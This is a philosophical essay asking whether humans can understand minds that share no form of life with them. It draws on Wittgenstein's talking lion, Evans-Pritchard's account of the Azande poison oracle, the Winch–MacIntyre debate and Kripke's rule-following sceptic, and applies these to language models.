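# Whether humans can understand a mind they share no form of life with

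## What it means to understand another mind

Can people understand a mind whose way of living they do not share? Anthropologists face this question when they study distant cultures, and biologists face it when they study animals. It now also arises for neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following steps a programmer wrote out. Some philosophers answer that we cannot, because an agent's words and actions get their meaning from the life around them. On this view, an outsider to that life could collect any number of recordings and measurements without understanding what the words and actions mean. The best-known statement of the view is Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk.

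Whether we can understand another mind depends a good deal on what "understand" means, because people use the word for several achievements that do not always go together. The Norwegian vision researcher Knut Nordby could explain how colour vision works but did not know what it is like to have it. As he described in *Vision in a Complete Achromat*, he saw no colours at all. His retinas had no cones, the cells that colour vision depends on, or too few to make a measurable difference, and red looked to him like a very dark grey. As a boy he memorised the colours of his clothes so that people would stop quizzing him. As an adult he would call a book red if he happened to know that it was, since this made conversation easier. He knew the physics of colour and the physiology of the receptors thoroughly, but he wrote that none of it helped him to understand "the true nature of colours". When two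 colleagues spent a day showing him coloured lights and trying to foil every trick he used to guess the hue, he did no better than chance.

### Five kinds of understanding

Understanding an agent can mean at least five things. A neighbour who suffers from migraines can illustrate all of them.

Predicting an agent means forecasting what it will do, and the forecast can be tested by waiting to see what happens. Someone who has lived next door to a woman for a year may know that she will draw the curtains when she comes home early, but know nothing else about this habit.

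Translating an agent means saying in one's own terms what its words or signals mean. If the neighbour is Portuguese and mutters "enxaqueca", a person who can put this into English as "migraine" has translated her. Translation can also make prediction possible. Wittgenstein imagined an explorer among people who speak only in monologue. If the explorer could translate their speech, he could also predict their actions, because he would overhear them making their decisions.

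Explaining an agent's mechanism means showing how its parts produce what it does. A neurologist can try to explain a migraine this way and test the explanation by intervening. If the explanation is right, a drug that blocks the relevant receptor should cut the attack short.

Understanding another mind can also mean grasping its reasons, which is to see what, from its own point of view, counts in favour of acting as it does. The neighbour draws the curtains because light makes the pain worse and she wants it to stop. Morales, in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*, discusses the philosopher Stephen Grimm's view that understanding people requires seeing what they take to be good, as well as grasping how causes fit together. The obvious way to check the neighbour's reason is to ask her. Another is to remove the reason, say by taking the bulb out of the lamp, and see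 whether she still reaches for the switch.

Understanding another mind can mean knowing what its experience is like. Nordby lacked this knowledge for colour, and a doctor who has never had a migraine lacks it for migraine. Nobody has a settled test for it. The day with the coloured lights showed that Nordby could not tell hues apart, which is good evidence that he did not know how they look to others. But a person who could tell them apart might still see the colours differently from everyone else.

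None of the five kinds of understanding is the only real one. An argument that we cannot understand some agent's reasons or experiences does not rule out the other kinds, unless someone shows that they depend on the kind we cannot have.

### Forms of life, and what it is to share one

The case against outsiders rests on Wittgenstein's term "form of life", which means the shared background of activities, reactions and ways of living in which words have their use. Boncompagni (2015), in *Elucidating Forms of Life*, counts five occurrences of the term in the *Investigations* and traces the idea to an English draft that uses "culture" instead. When Wittgenstein corrected a friend's translation, he accepted "way of living" for the term.

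*Forms of Life* (Hacker, 2015) illustrates the idea with measurement. Two people may agree that a ruler is one metre long, but their agreement means nothing unless they also agree on how to measure, by laying the ruler alongside an object and reading off the length, and mostly get the same results. If everyone who used a ruler got a different answer, people would stop measuring and stop talking about metres. This agreement in what people do is deeper than any agreement in opinion. Measuring is a practice, a regular activity that several agents teach, carry on and correct among themselves. A form of life contains many practices.

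Moyal-Sharrock (2015), in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life, and Ways of Living*, follows Gertrude Conway in distinguishing the one human form of life from the many local forms of human life. All people breathe, eat, feel pain and live among others with whom they talk, but only some make maps, do algebra, elect parliaments or read the future in a chicken's entrails. The meaning of "Don't cry" depends on both. The words make sense to anyone, because human beings sometimes cry, but in one culture they are used to console a mourner and in another to remind a man that men are not supposed to cry.

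Hacker rejects the idea of a single human form of life. He thinks forms of life belong to cultures and epochs, and that the Elizabethans did not share ours although they spoke English. Counting past a thousand comes naturally to people who were taught to, while some societies were content with "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, many". Hacker also thinks it is pointless to ask whether two groups share a form of life without saying what the question is for. The disagreement is therefore less serious than it looks, because one can speak of the human form of life when comparing humans with lions and of local forms when comparing peoples.

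"Sharing" is ambiguous too. It can mean taking part now, in the way that a practising Catholic shares the life of a parish and an atheist who has written its history does not. It can mean being able to learn to take part, as a child or an immigrant can. Moyal-Sharrock's condition is close to this, since she holds that understanding a form of human life requires being able to share its perspective but not belonging to it. Or it can mean having a common human nature, which Wittgenstein seems to have had in mind when he named "the common behaviour of mankind" as our guide to an unknown language.

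Which minds we can understand depends on which of these readings we accept. If sharing a form of life means taking part in it now, nobody alive understands the Romans. If it means being able to learn it, we could understand the Romans, and perhaps also an animal or a machine whose activities a person could join. If it means having a common human nature, we could understand people of every human culture but no other mind, however intelligent.

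Interpreters also disagree about what kind of thing a form of life is. Boncompagni sorts them into those who take it to be empirical, something an anthropologist could observe and describe, and those who take it to be transcendental, a condition for making sense of anything. On the transcendental view, nobody can step outside their own form of life to inspect another, and if there are several, each people will see the others from within its own and may well distort them.

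### The shared-practice argument

These ideas lead to an argument that Wittgenstein never set out in steps and, if Hacker reads him correctly, did not believe.

1. Understanding an agent requires grasping its meanings: what its words, signals and actions amount to.
2. Practices fix those meanings.
3. Only those who share a practice can grasp the meanings it fixes.
4. Humans do not share the practices of the agent in question, be it a lion, a whale or a neural network.

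Therefore humans cannot understand that agent, however much data they collect.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to resist it has to give up one of them.

The quickest way to resist the argument is to reject premise 1. Someone who knows no Portuguese can predict that the neighbour will draw the curtains, and a neurologist who knows none can explain the attack. A defender may answer that "understanding a mind" here means translating and grasping reasons, not predicting behaviour or explaining its mechanism. The argument then survives, but with a narrower conclusion.

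Premise 2 rests on the idea that signs mean nothing by themselves. Wittgenstein wrote that a traveller goes by a signpost only in so far as there is a custom of using signposts. He also concluded that nobody can obey a rule "privately", because people can think they are obeying one when they are not. Some who reject the premise treat a language as a calculus, in which the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Hacker names Gottlob Frege, Bertrand Russell and the young Wittgenstein among these philosophers. Others explain meaning by contact with things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells Stevan Harnad's comparison with a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary: at some point a symbol has to connect with something outside the language. That connection may be social or perceptual. To the extent that it is perceptual,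 two creatures could mean the same thing by a signal without sharing any practice.

*Expertise revisited I* (2016) rejects premise 3. It grants that language and practical activity together give rise to a group's form of life, but holds that an individual can understand that form of life completely through the language alone. On this view, a creature that cannot sit may still learn what a chair is, provided it can join the talk of a community that sits. Nordby's handling of colour words fits this proposal fairly well, though his own verdict on what he was missing is hard to reconcile with "completely". Peter Winch, in Boncompagni's summary, approached other cultures differently. He started from birth, death and sexual relations, which concern every people, and asked us to extend our own way of life until it makes room for theirs. A linguist engaged in radical interpretation, working out what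 speakers mean and believe with no dictionary or interpreter, also assumes that premise 3 is false, at least if sharing a form of life means already taking part in it.

Premise 4 needs checking case by case, and opinions differ widely on whether it holds for language models, the networks behind chatbots. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, contends that these models "do" language without understanding it, and that they capture human practices. *Understanding AI* (2024) treats participation as a matter of degree. On its account, models join our language-games (Wittgenstein's word for language together with the actions it is woven into) to the extent that we include them in our linguistic practices, much as children grow into a community of speakers. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, disagrees, arguing that when a person and a model exchange words, only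 the person judges whether the output is correct, and only people are accountable for the consequences. In Fenoglio's view, greater ability would not change this, because taking part in a practice means holding a position in which others can challenge and sanction you, and no test of behaviour can establish that a system holds one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

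### A child's upbringing and a model's training

How much a language model has in common with the people who use it depends partly on how it learned language. According to Wittgenstein, children learn language through training rather than explanation. In his simple example, a builder calls out "slab" or "beam" to an assistant who has learned to bring the right stone. A teacher points and says the word, the child repeats it and acts on it, and the teacher responds with agreement, rejection or encouragement. When a child hurts itself and cries, adults teach it exclamations and later sentences, which come to replace the crying. Shanahan (2022) emphasizes in *Talking About Large Language Models* that an infant is born into a community of speakers and learns by interacting with them and with the world they share.

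A language model begins with text. Engineers cut a vast body of human writing into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The model itself, as Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, defines it in the strict sense, is a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token the human writer actually put there, and adjusts the model a little so that this token would have scored higher. For a text made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the sum

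−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave the actual words little chance. After enough of this, the opening "The first person to walk on the Moon was" yields "Neil Armstrong".

Developers then train the model on feedback. People compare or rate its answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that responds to questions and declines some requests. A further stage uses tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests, and strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

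Parts of a model's training resemble a child's upbringing. Adults correct the child, raters correct the model, and both learn the words of a community that existed before them. But the aims differ. *Wittgenstein says*, a blog post about ChatGPT, argues that if people had developed language only to make the next word predictable, their best policy would be to say nothing or repeat one word, and nobody would inform, promise or greet. It argues that training for helpfulness changes this only slightly, since being a helpful assistant is one language-game among very many. However, the people who wrote the training text were informing, promising and greeting one another, so a model that predicts their words well has had to pick up some of the regularities of those activities, though it has not had to act on the words, as a builder's assistant does when told to fetch a slab. Training on checkable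 tasks adds a standard from outside the text, but a much narrower one than a family applies to a child.

In the 2022 paper, Shanahan concluded that a simple question-answering system cannot take full part in human talk about truth, because it does not inhabit the world its users share. He expressly allowed that it might one day be right to ascribe beliefs to some system built on a language model. In 2024 he objected to readers who had taken the paper to be reductionist.

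In one respect, a model is far easier to inspect than a child, because developers can copy out every number in its computation, which no neuroscientist can do for a brain. Some of these numbers are weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training changes the weights, and they stay fixed once it ends. The other numbers are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. A question about the Moon and a question about migraine use the same weights but produce different activations. A list of all these numbers does very little to explain the network. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by its internal mechanisms, for instance by searching the activations for features, which are patterns that researchers can link to something describable, such as a bridge or a language. Someone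 who accepts premise 3 will reply that even a successful explanation of the mechanism brings nobody closer to what the network means, if it means anything.

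## Wittgenstein's talking lion and the strange country

Wittgenstein's remark about the lion is one sentence: "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it." People usually quote it alone, and then it looks like a short version of the shared-practice argument. Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, blames this habit for most of the disagreement about what the sentence means. In the *Investigations*, it follows several remarks about what people are saying when they call someone else's mind hidden.

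### The remarks around the lion

Wittgenstein says that when we see someone writhing in pain from an evident cause, we do not think that their feelings are hidden from us. He then turns to people who do puzzle us. We call some people transparent, but one human being can be a complete enigma to another. Travellers find this out in a strange country with entirely strange traditions, even if they have mastered its language. They know what the people are saying but still cannot find their feet with them. Wittgenstein adds that this is not because the travellers don't know what these people say to themselves.

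He then considers the sentence "I can't know what is going on in him", which a baffled traveller might say, and calls it a picture. It expresses the conviction that we cannot understand another person but gives no reason for it. Schroeder compares it with calling something a closed book, which tells others that we do not understand it but not why.

In an earlier manuscript version of the lion remark, Wittgenstein added that the lion becomes a riddle to us through a certain kind of behaviour. On that version, the lion is puzzling even before it speaks.

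### What the lion is an example of

Wittgenstein only needed an example of a creature that seems alien, so anyone who finds lions easy to understand can think of a stranger animal. Some readers have instead taken his remark as an empirical claim about lions. Schroeder mentions the zoologist Marc Bekoff, who objected, perhaps correctly, that people can understand what cats communicate perfectly well.

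Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker took the remark to mean that a lion's natural behaviour is so remote from ours that no noise it made could count as talking. In their view, the talking lion of a fairy tale is really a human being in the shape of a lion. Schroeder finds this plausible but doubts that Wittgenstein meant it, because the remark would be an odd way to make the point. Someone who thought time travel impossible would hardly say that if you could travel back in time, you could not reach the eighteenth century.

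Hanjo Glock supposed instead that lions might have a complex language of growls and roars, which we could never learn because their form of life is too alien. This reading is the closest to the shared-practice argument. But it fits badly with Wittgenstein's view, elsewhere in the *Investigations*, that we could not call noises a language if we could not learn to understand them. The German pronoun in the remark also counts against it, because it refers to the lion and not to its language.

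The philosopher Steven Burns, in "If a Lion Could Talk" (1994), also starts from foreign ways of life but reaches a milder conclusion. Talking is a skill that speakers learn from one another, so a talking lion would have to belong to a community with its own conventions and expectations. We might know its words but miss their significance, much as a musician can read every note of an unfamiliar piece without knowing how to play it. Burns thought that the shared practices we would need to understand the lion could be built, but that this would take years.

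Schroeder reads Wittgenstein as attacking the idea that understanding someone means seeing what is going on inside them. If that idea were right, a lion would stop being a puzzle once it put its thoughts into words. But when a male lion takes over a pride and kills all the male cubs, Schroeder argues, his behaviour would be no less strange if he announced it beforehand. The example is a little unfair, since an announcement would tell us very little. If the lion explained that lionesses without cubs are ready to mate again sooner, we would learn something, though perhaps more about why evolution favoured the habit than about why it appealed to him. Still, Schroeder's reading has the best evidence, because Wittgenstein's manuscripts continue the lion remark in this direction.

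### Looking inside a mind

Wittgenstein adds that even if someone were to express everything "within him", we would not necessarily understand him. He then imagines a person who gets angry when we see no reason for it and is unmoved by things that excite us.

The word "necessarily" matters here because hearing someone's thoughts can sometimes help us understand them. Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, quotes a neighbouring passage about a man who behaves as though complicated thoughts were going on in him. Wittgenstein grants that if the man recited these thoughts, we would see how they led to his actions and he would no longer be a riddle. Hearing them can help if we lacked a train of reasoning, but if someone's reactions themselves are foreign to us, even a full report of them may not help us understand.

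In a related remark, Wittgenstein says that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Schroeder explains that an omniscient God would know whom we meant, but not from the words and images passing through our heads. Suppose a man who knows two women called Anna says "Anna has moved away", and all that crosses his mind is the name and an image of a removal van. Neither the name nor the van shows which Anna he meant. To find out, one would have to know what the conversation had been about, or ask him. Schroeder's own example is someone who says "Let's play chess" when there are several regional versions of the game. He can tell you which version he meant, but he cannot have run through all its rules in the three seconds it took him to speak.

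The remark about God concerns only what passes through a person's consciousness, so something in the man's head may still bear on which Anna he meant. He can say which one when asked, and this ability presumably depends on his brain. Schroeder claims that understanding is itself an ability. He also claims that no thought or image contains all its applications in advance, and Wittgenstein makes the same point about following a rule.

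Predicting someone's behaviour is not enough to understand them either. Wittgenstein suggests that, after some experience, we might know how the man with the strange anger will react and still be unable to follow him. Schroeder illustrates this with a Monty Python sketch in which a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress". The customers soon learn to expect this without understanding his reasons, if he has any.

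Schroeder finds a still more demanding sense of understanding in these remarks. If someone makes a slightly bawdy joke that I find childish, I may know well that it was a joke and why he made it, but I cannot play along. To understand him in this sense, I would have to be able to imagine doing the same myself, which would require some agreement between us in taste and moral outlook. This sense suits Wittgenstein's own examples, one of which was how Englishwomen seem to Europeans. But many people do not understand their own colleagues in this sense, so failing to understand a mind this way is poor evidence that we cannot understand it in any other.

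Sandis distinguishes between understanding a person's words and understanding the person. Wittgenstein's traveller understands only the words, and Wittgenstein himself ended up in the same position with his friend Piero Sraffa. He wrote to Sraffa in August 1949 that some people cannot make themselves understood to each other, except in a very narrow field, and that to see why, one has to think of the differences between their whole lives. He thought people overlook this because they all look so much alike, and that it would be plainer if some of them resembled elephants and others cats or fish. The two men were both human, shared a language and had talked for years. Sandis concludes that the barrier between such people is biographical, rather than metaphysical or even biological.

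### The Azande and the poison oracle

The strange country philosophers have argued about most is that of the Azande, who live on the divide between the Nile and the Uele river in central Africa. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard spent twenty months with them while the region was under colonial rule. Witchcraft came into almost everything they did, but they used it alongside ordinary causes, as Evans-Pritchard explained in *Witchcraft* (1935). If termites ate through the supports of a granary and it fell on a man resting underneath, Azande knew that termites had weakened it. Witchcraft explained why it fell while that man was under it. Evans-Pritchard also reported that a potter who had chosen the right clay and kneaded out all the grit would blame witchcraft if his pots still cracked. But Azande put avoidable mistakes down to incompetence, and nobody could plead witchcraft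 as an excuse for adultery or lying.

Azande consulted oracles to find out who was bewitching them, and the poison oracle had the greatest authority among those open to ordinary people. *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (French, 2011) describes how it worked. The operator mixed water with a red powder made from a forest creeper, gave the paste to a chicken and put a question to the oracle. The bird's death or survival gave the answer. The powder was probably related to strychnine and varied a good deal in strength, so some chickens died at once and others showed no effect. A verdict was valid only if a second chicken had the opposite result from the first, so a batch of poison that killed every chicken, or none, could never convict anyone.

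Evans-Pritchard learned to live by this procedure. *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion*, by Dennis and Rooke, reproduces a passage from his 1937 book on the Azande in which he says he kept a supply of the poison for his household and neighbours and regulated his affairs by its decisions. He found this as satisfactory as any other way he knew of running a home. French quotes him as saying he had no difficulty using Zande notions as the Azande themselves did.

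He also thought that he had found a contradiction in their beliefs. Azande held that a witch's body contains a special substance, which they could look for in the intestines after death, and that children inherit it. French sets out the problem in steps that he takes from the philosopher Richard Jennings:

1. All witches, and only witches, have witchcraft substance.
2. A witch's children of the same sex always inherit it.
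3. A Zande clan is a group of people related through the male line.
4. A certain man of the clan is a witch.
5. Therefore every man of the clan is a witch.

Strictly, the conclusion also requires that a man can get the substance only from his father. Then the witch's father had it too, as did each of his forefathers back to the founder of the clan, who passed it down to every man in the clan. According to Evans-Pritchard, Azande saw the sense of the argument but did not accept the conclusion. Accepting it would have led them into contradiction, since one post-mortem that found the substance would have shown that every man in the clan was a witch, and another that found none in the witch's cousin would have shown that they were not.

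Evans-Pritchard's explanation was that Azande had no theoretical interest in the subject and did not have to face the problem in the situations where they used their beliefs. His description of an accusation supports this. A sick man asked the oracle whether a particular neighbour, normally someone he was on bad terms with, was bewitching him now, rather than asking who was a witch. A neighbour whom the oracle named would say that he was sorry and had known nothing, then blow some water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill, which settled the matter. Nobody had to decide whether the neighbour's second cousins were witches too. In practice Azande regarded only a witch's close paternal kinsmen as witches, and when Evans-Pritchard pressed them they might say that a man's witchcraft substance was "cool" and did nothing.

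Azande beliefs about vengeance raised another difficulty. Azande put almost every death down to witchcraft, and under British rule the relatives could avenge it only by making magic to kill the witch. When somebody nearby died, the oracle declared that the magic had worked. But the dead man's own family also blamed witchcraft and made magic, so one family saw his death as a just punishment and the other saw it as murder. Few people could notice this, because the families kept the names of their victims secret. The princes knew, since their oracles confirmed each case. When Evans-Pritchard asked Prince Gangura how he could accept the same death as both, the prince smiled and admitted that all was not well with the present system.

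Azande still cared about contradictions. If the two chickens gave conflicting answers, they rejected the verdict and had to start again, because they could not act on it. Other failures troubled them less. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) notes that when events proved the oracle wrong, they could explain its failure by something else they believed in, such as witchcraft or a broken taboo.

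The sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor took the inheritance puzzle as a sign that logic itself varies between cultures. Triplett, in *Azande Logic Versus Western Logic?* (1988), answered that Zande reasoning was "impeccably Aristotelian" because Azande who faced a conclusion they knew to be false gave up one of the premises, as anyone would. Jennings replied that these were the improvised answers of individuals and not established Zande thought. French compares Zande ideas about witchcraft with most people's ideas about electricity. Most people know that electricity works and can kill, have only a vague notion of how, and assume that an expert could tell them more. Evans-Pritchard had noticed similar doubts among the Azande, who sometimes told him to ask an older man or a witch-doctor. French's comparison explains why the Azande did not mind unresolved questions, and it does so without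 attributing a separate logic to them. Despite their differences, the disputants understand the Zande argument well enough to say which premise they would keep and which they would drop.

### Winch, MacIntyre and a shared core of reasoning

Peter Winch admired Evans-Pritchard's work but objected to one part of it in "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964). Evans-Pritchard had said that witches, as Azande conceive them, cannot exist, and that the scientific view of the world agrees with reality while the magical view does not. According to Lukes (1967), in *Some problems about rationality*, Winch replied that we cannot tell the real from the unreal without understanding how that distinction works in the language being used. Winch held that Azande were not trying to build a theory of the world, and that the European had misunderstood them by pressing their thought towards a contradiction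 where it would not naturally go.

*Synopsis of Winch*, by Lukes, records Winch's view that the truth of a belief depends on something independent of the believer, and that any way of reasoning has to meet some demand for consistency. But Winch held that we can learn what counts as consistency in a society only by studying its wider life. He also suggested that a Zande magical rite for the crops might express a recognition that life is subject to chance, rather than being a failed attempt at farming technology. The rite might also help people live with misfortune and the resentments it brings.

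Evans-Pritchard's evidence does not fully fit this proposal. French quotes him as saying that Azande insisted on proof that a magic worked before they would use it, and that the test of magic was experience. People who only wanted to express an attitude to misfortune would not need a test. The rites may well have been meant both to express an attitude and to produce results.

Alasdair MacIntyre thought that we cannot explain what people do independently of our own norms of rationality. He wrote that the explanation of why a society regards certain criteria as rational begins with the fact that they are rational. His hardest case was a report of aboriginal people who carried about a stick or stone and treated it as the soul of its owner. Anyone who lost it anointed himself as though for burial. MacIntyre said that we meet a blank wall here. Winch looked for something similar in our own lives,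 and Burns illustrates his reply with an engagement ring that is also a family heirloom. A man who lost such a ring through carelessness might well feel remorse and make some gesture of mortification, and we could make sense of this.

Winch also pointed out that MacIntyre used "intelligible" in two senses. MacIntyre wanted to make it intelligible to us why people find some of their practices intelligible when in fact those practices are not. Dennis and Rooke side with Winch and hold that one cannot aim both to understand a culture and to explain it as a series of errors. That seems too strong, because Evans-Pritchard wrote flatly that witchcraft was impossible and still learned to consult the oracle.

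Lukes argued instead that some criteria of rationality depend on context, but others apply to every belief in every society. If a people's criteria differed from ours altogether, he thought, we could never know it, because we could not understand them without a reality common to them and us. (Donald Davidson later made a related argument about conceptual schemes.) Lukes and Martin Hollis afterwards called the common core a "bridgehead". It consists of everyday beliefs about what anyone can observe, together with some elementary logic, and outsiders work from it towards the beliefs that puzzle them. The poison oracle shows how this might work. Evans-Pritchard and the Azande agreed about whether a chicken was dead, and that it could not be both dead and alive. If they had not, he could hardly have discovered what they took its death to mean.

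Barnes and Bloor rejected the bridgehead, arguing that even simple observational beliefs vary between cultures and that logicians disagree about logic. This is a good argument against a fixed list of beliefs that all peoples share. It is weaker against the more modest claim that each interpreter needs some agreement to start from, and that this agreement may differ from place to place.

Ernest Gellner worried about the opposite danger, that an anthropologist determined to find every belief sensible will always succeed. Evans-Pritchard's later book on the Nuer, a people of what is now South Sudan, contains a possible example. The Nuer told him that a twin is a bird, and they meant more than that twins are like birds. He explained that they associate both with Spirit, and that twins, like birds, are "people of the above". He may well have been right. But if an anthropologist rules out absurd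 beliefs before the fieldwork begins, finding none doesn't show that he has understood anybody. Evans-Pritchard's use of the oracle is better evidence, because the Azande around him could have told him that he was doing it wrong, though we have only his word for how well he did.

### Birth, death and sexual relations

Winch started from the "limiting notions" of birth, death and sexual relations. These suggest where an anthropologist might look for the point of a custom, though they do not settle what it means. Much of Zande witchcraft involves them. Relatives have to avenge a death, sons inherit a substance from their fathers, and the potter abstains from sex on the night before he digs his clay. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog stress in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea* that Winch did not regard religion, science or witch-hunts as isolated. He thought each has meaning only through its connections with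 a wider human life.

*Winch and Wittgenstein* (2008) objects that we cannot understand what life and death mean to a people until we know what they take to be real. The example of the Azande partly supports this. An outsider who knows only that the Azande mourn their dead, as everybody does, will not see why mourners wait for an oracle before they stop, unless the outsider also knows that they believe a witch caused the death. Death therefore gives the outsider a place to begin, but the outsider has to learn the beliefs about witchcraft separately.

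Winch was writing about human beings, and it is not clear how far his answer extends beyond them. Sandis points out that we share birth, mating and death with other animals, along with hunger and thirst, but not marriage or religion. Winch's three notions therefore give us something in common with a lion, but much less than with the Azande. For Winch, people are linked because birth and death have a place in their idea of what a life amounts to, and we do not know that lions have any such idea.

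Winch's list would not help us understand an intelligent creature that never ages and reproduces by copying itself, but his method might. He looked for a situation in our own lives that resembled the one that puzzled him, and we could use situations that are not on his list. His reading of Zande magic depended on the fact that people's plans can fail through no fault of their own. A creature that makes plans would face this too, even if it could not die. If it could notice the same objects and events as we do, we would also share the kind of common ground that Lukes described. We could then probably translate its simpler statements and predict some of its behavior. It would be harder to tell whether a failed plan mattered to it in anything like the way a lost harvest matters to a farmer.

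Glock was less hopeful. He held that we can understand a foreign language only if we share perceptual capacities, needs and emotions with its speakers, and that we would presumably be at a loss with spherical Martians. A language model is an odd case because it doesn't mate or grow old, but it learned its words from people who do.

### Difficulty or impossibility

Nothing in the surrounding remarks supports a literal reading of the lion remark, on which we could not understand the lion. Wittgenstein's traveller finds the people hard to understand on arriving in the strange country, but Wittgenstein gives no reason to think that ten years there would make no difference. Sandis, in *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Others*, describes the problem as psychological and cultural, arising in practice when we share few norms and practices with someone. In the earlier essay, he says it would be bizarre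 if people had to share a form of life, in the cultural sense, before they could even begin to understand each other.

Long acquaintance does not always bring understanding. Elizabeth Anscombe, who translated the *Investigations*, said that she knew Wittgenstein well and was very sure that she did not understand him. But Evans-Pritchard came to understand a good deal in twenty months. Although he had not grown up with the oracle and did not believe in it, he learned what questions to put to it and what to do with the answers. His case counts heavily against premise 3 of the shared-practice argument if "sharing a practice" means having belonged to it from the start or believing what the other participants believe. It does not refute a weaker version of the premise, which requires only that an outsider be able to learn to take part, because he did learn to.

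This weaker version is the one that casts doubt on whether we can understand lions. A zoologist can watch a pride for years and learn to predict its behavior very well, but she cannot join the hunt, and no lion will correct her if she misreads what it is doing. A talking lion would in this respect be easier to understand than real lions, because it could tell her when she was wrong.

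## The pupil who continues the series differently

Premise 2 of the shared-practice argument, that practices fix meanings, gets much of its support from Wittgenstein's story about a pupil learning arithmetic. The pupil has mastered the natural numbers and is learning to obey orders of the form "+n". Given the order "+2", he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and he has passed his teacher's tests on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue "+2" beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

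The teacher tells the pupil to look at what he has done, but the pupil can't see anything wrong. He thought this was what the teacher wanted. He may point to the earlier numbers and say that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this person naturally takes "+2" the way we would take an order to add 2 until we reach 1000, then 4 until we reach 2000, then 6 until we reach 3000, and so on. The pupil resembles someone who, when we point at a thing, naturally looks from our fingertip back towards our wrist.

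### Why more examples do not settle it

The teacher could write out more examples, but any list a teacher can write is finite, and a finite list fits infinitely many rules. If the opening 0 is term 0, the teacher's rule makes the nth term 2n. The pupil's rule also gives 2n up to n = 500, then gives 4n − 1000 for the next 250 terms. Both rules produce the same 501 numbers from 0 to 1000, so no test in that range could have told them apart. Examples up to 2000 would rule out the pupil's rule, but not another rule that matches the teacher's up to 2000 and differs after that.

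The teacher could also explain the rule in words, for example as "write the next but one number after every number you write". But Ginsborg points out in *Wittgenstein on Going On* that someone might use "every number" to mean every number up to 1000. A rule for reading "every number" would also contain words that someone could misread. Wittgenstein says that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

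Wittgenstein asks whether what the teacher meant settles how the pupil should continue the series. When the teacher gave the order, did he also mean the pupil to write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034? He could not have thought of every such step, because there are infinitely many. Wittgenstein allows the teacher to say "I already knew that he ought to write 1002", but takes this to mean roughly that the teacher would have answered "1002" if someone had asked what comes after 1000. He compares it to someone saying that he would have jumped in after a man if the man had fallen into the water. That may well be true of the speaker, but it does not report anything he thought at the time.

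### Kripke's sceptic

The American philosopher Saul Kripke built a general argument on these remarks in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He described it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein would have accepted it.

Suppose that every number you have ever added was smaller than 57. (If you have added larger ones, choose a larger limit.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic replies that you should have said 5. By "plus", he suggests, you have always meant a different function, quus, which Kripke defined like this:

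x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

All your past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, and he grants you a perfect memory of everything you have done or thought. He asks which fact about you made "plus" mean addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that he is asking whether there was any fact about what you meant, not how you can be sure of it. If there was no such fact, a perfect memory will not help, and you do not mean anything definite by "plus" now either.

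The sceptic can do the same with words outside arithmetic. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Everything you have correctly called green up to now fits "grue" just as well. If the sceptic is right, nobody means anything by any word. Kripke himself called this conclusion "insane and intolerable".

Kripke made two demands on any answer. It must identify something that fits addition and none of its rivals, including rivals that nobody has thought of. It must also show why 125 is the answer you should give, not merely the one you do give. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), most philosophers accept that an answer must single out addition, but they disagree about the second demand. Some think that meaning something by a word obliges a speaker to use it in certain ways. Others think that "green"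 applies correctly to green things, but that this alone doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

### Dispositions and simplicity

A natural answer to the sceptic is that you would have said 125 if anyone had asked. On this view, what you mean by "plus" consists in how you are disposed to use it.

One difficulty is that your dispositions cover only finitely many sums. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, you might be disposed to give answers to sums you will never reach. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would still be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to do the sums.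 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that with such a brain you would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't give you the potential to be world champion.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that she means addition and has made a mistake, but if her dispositions fix what she means, she means some other function and her answer is correct. Jared Warren has proposed counting only what she is stably disposed to say when she is sober, rested and clear-headed. The encyclopedia's reply is that a clear-headed person who gives sums might still mean quus and be making a mistake, and that it is hard to rule this out without assuming that she means addition. That possibility is far-fetched, but so are all the sceptic's suggestions, and Warren's proposal was supposed to rule them out.

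Even a complete account of what you would say might not show what you should say. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, gives the example of salt, which is disposed to dissolve in water but does nothing wrong when it doesn't. Kripke thought that a machine built to add would not provide a standard for what you should say either.

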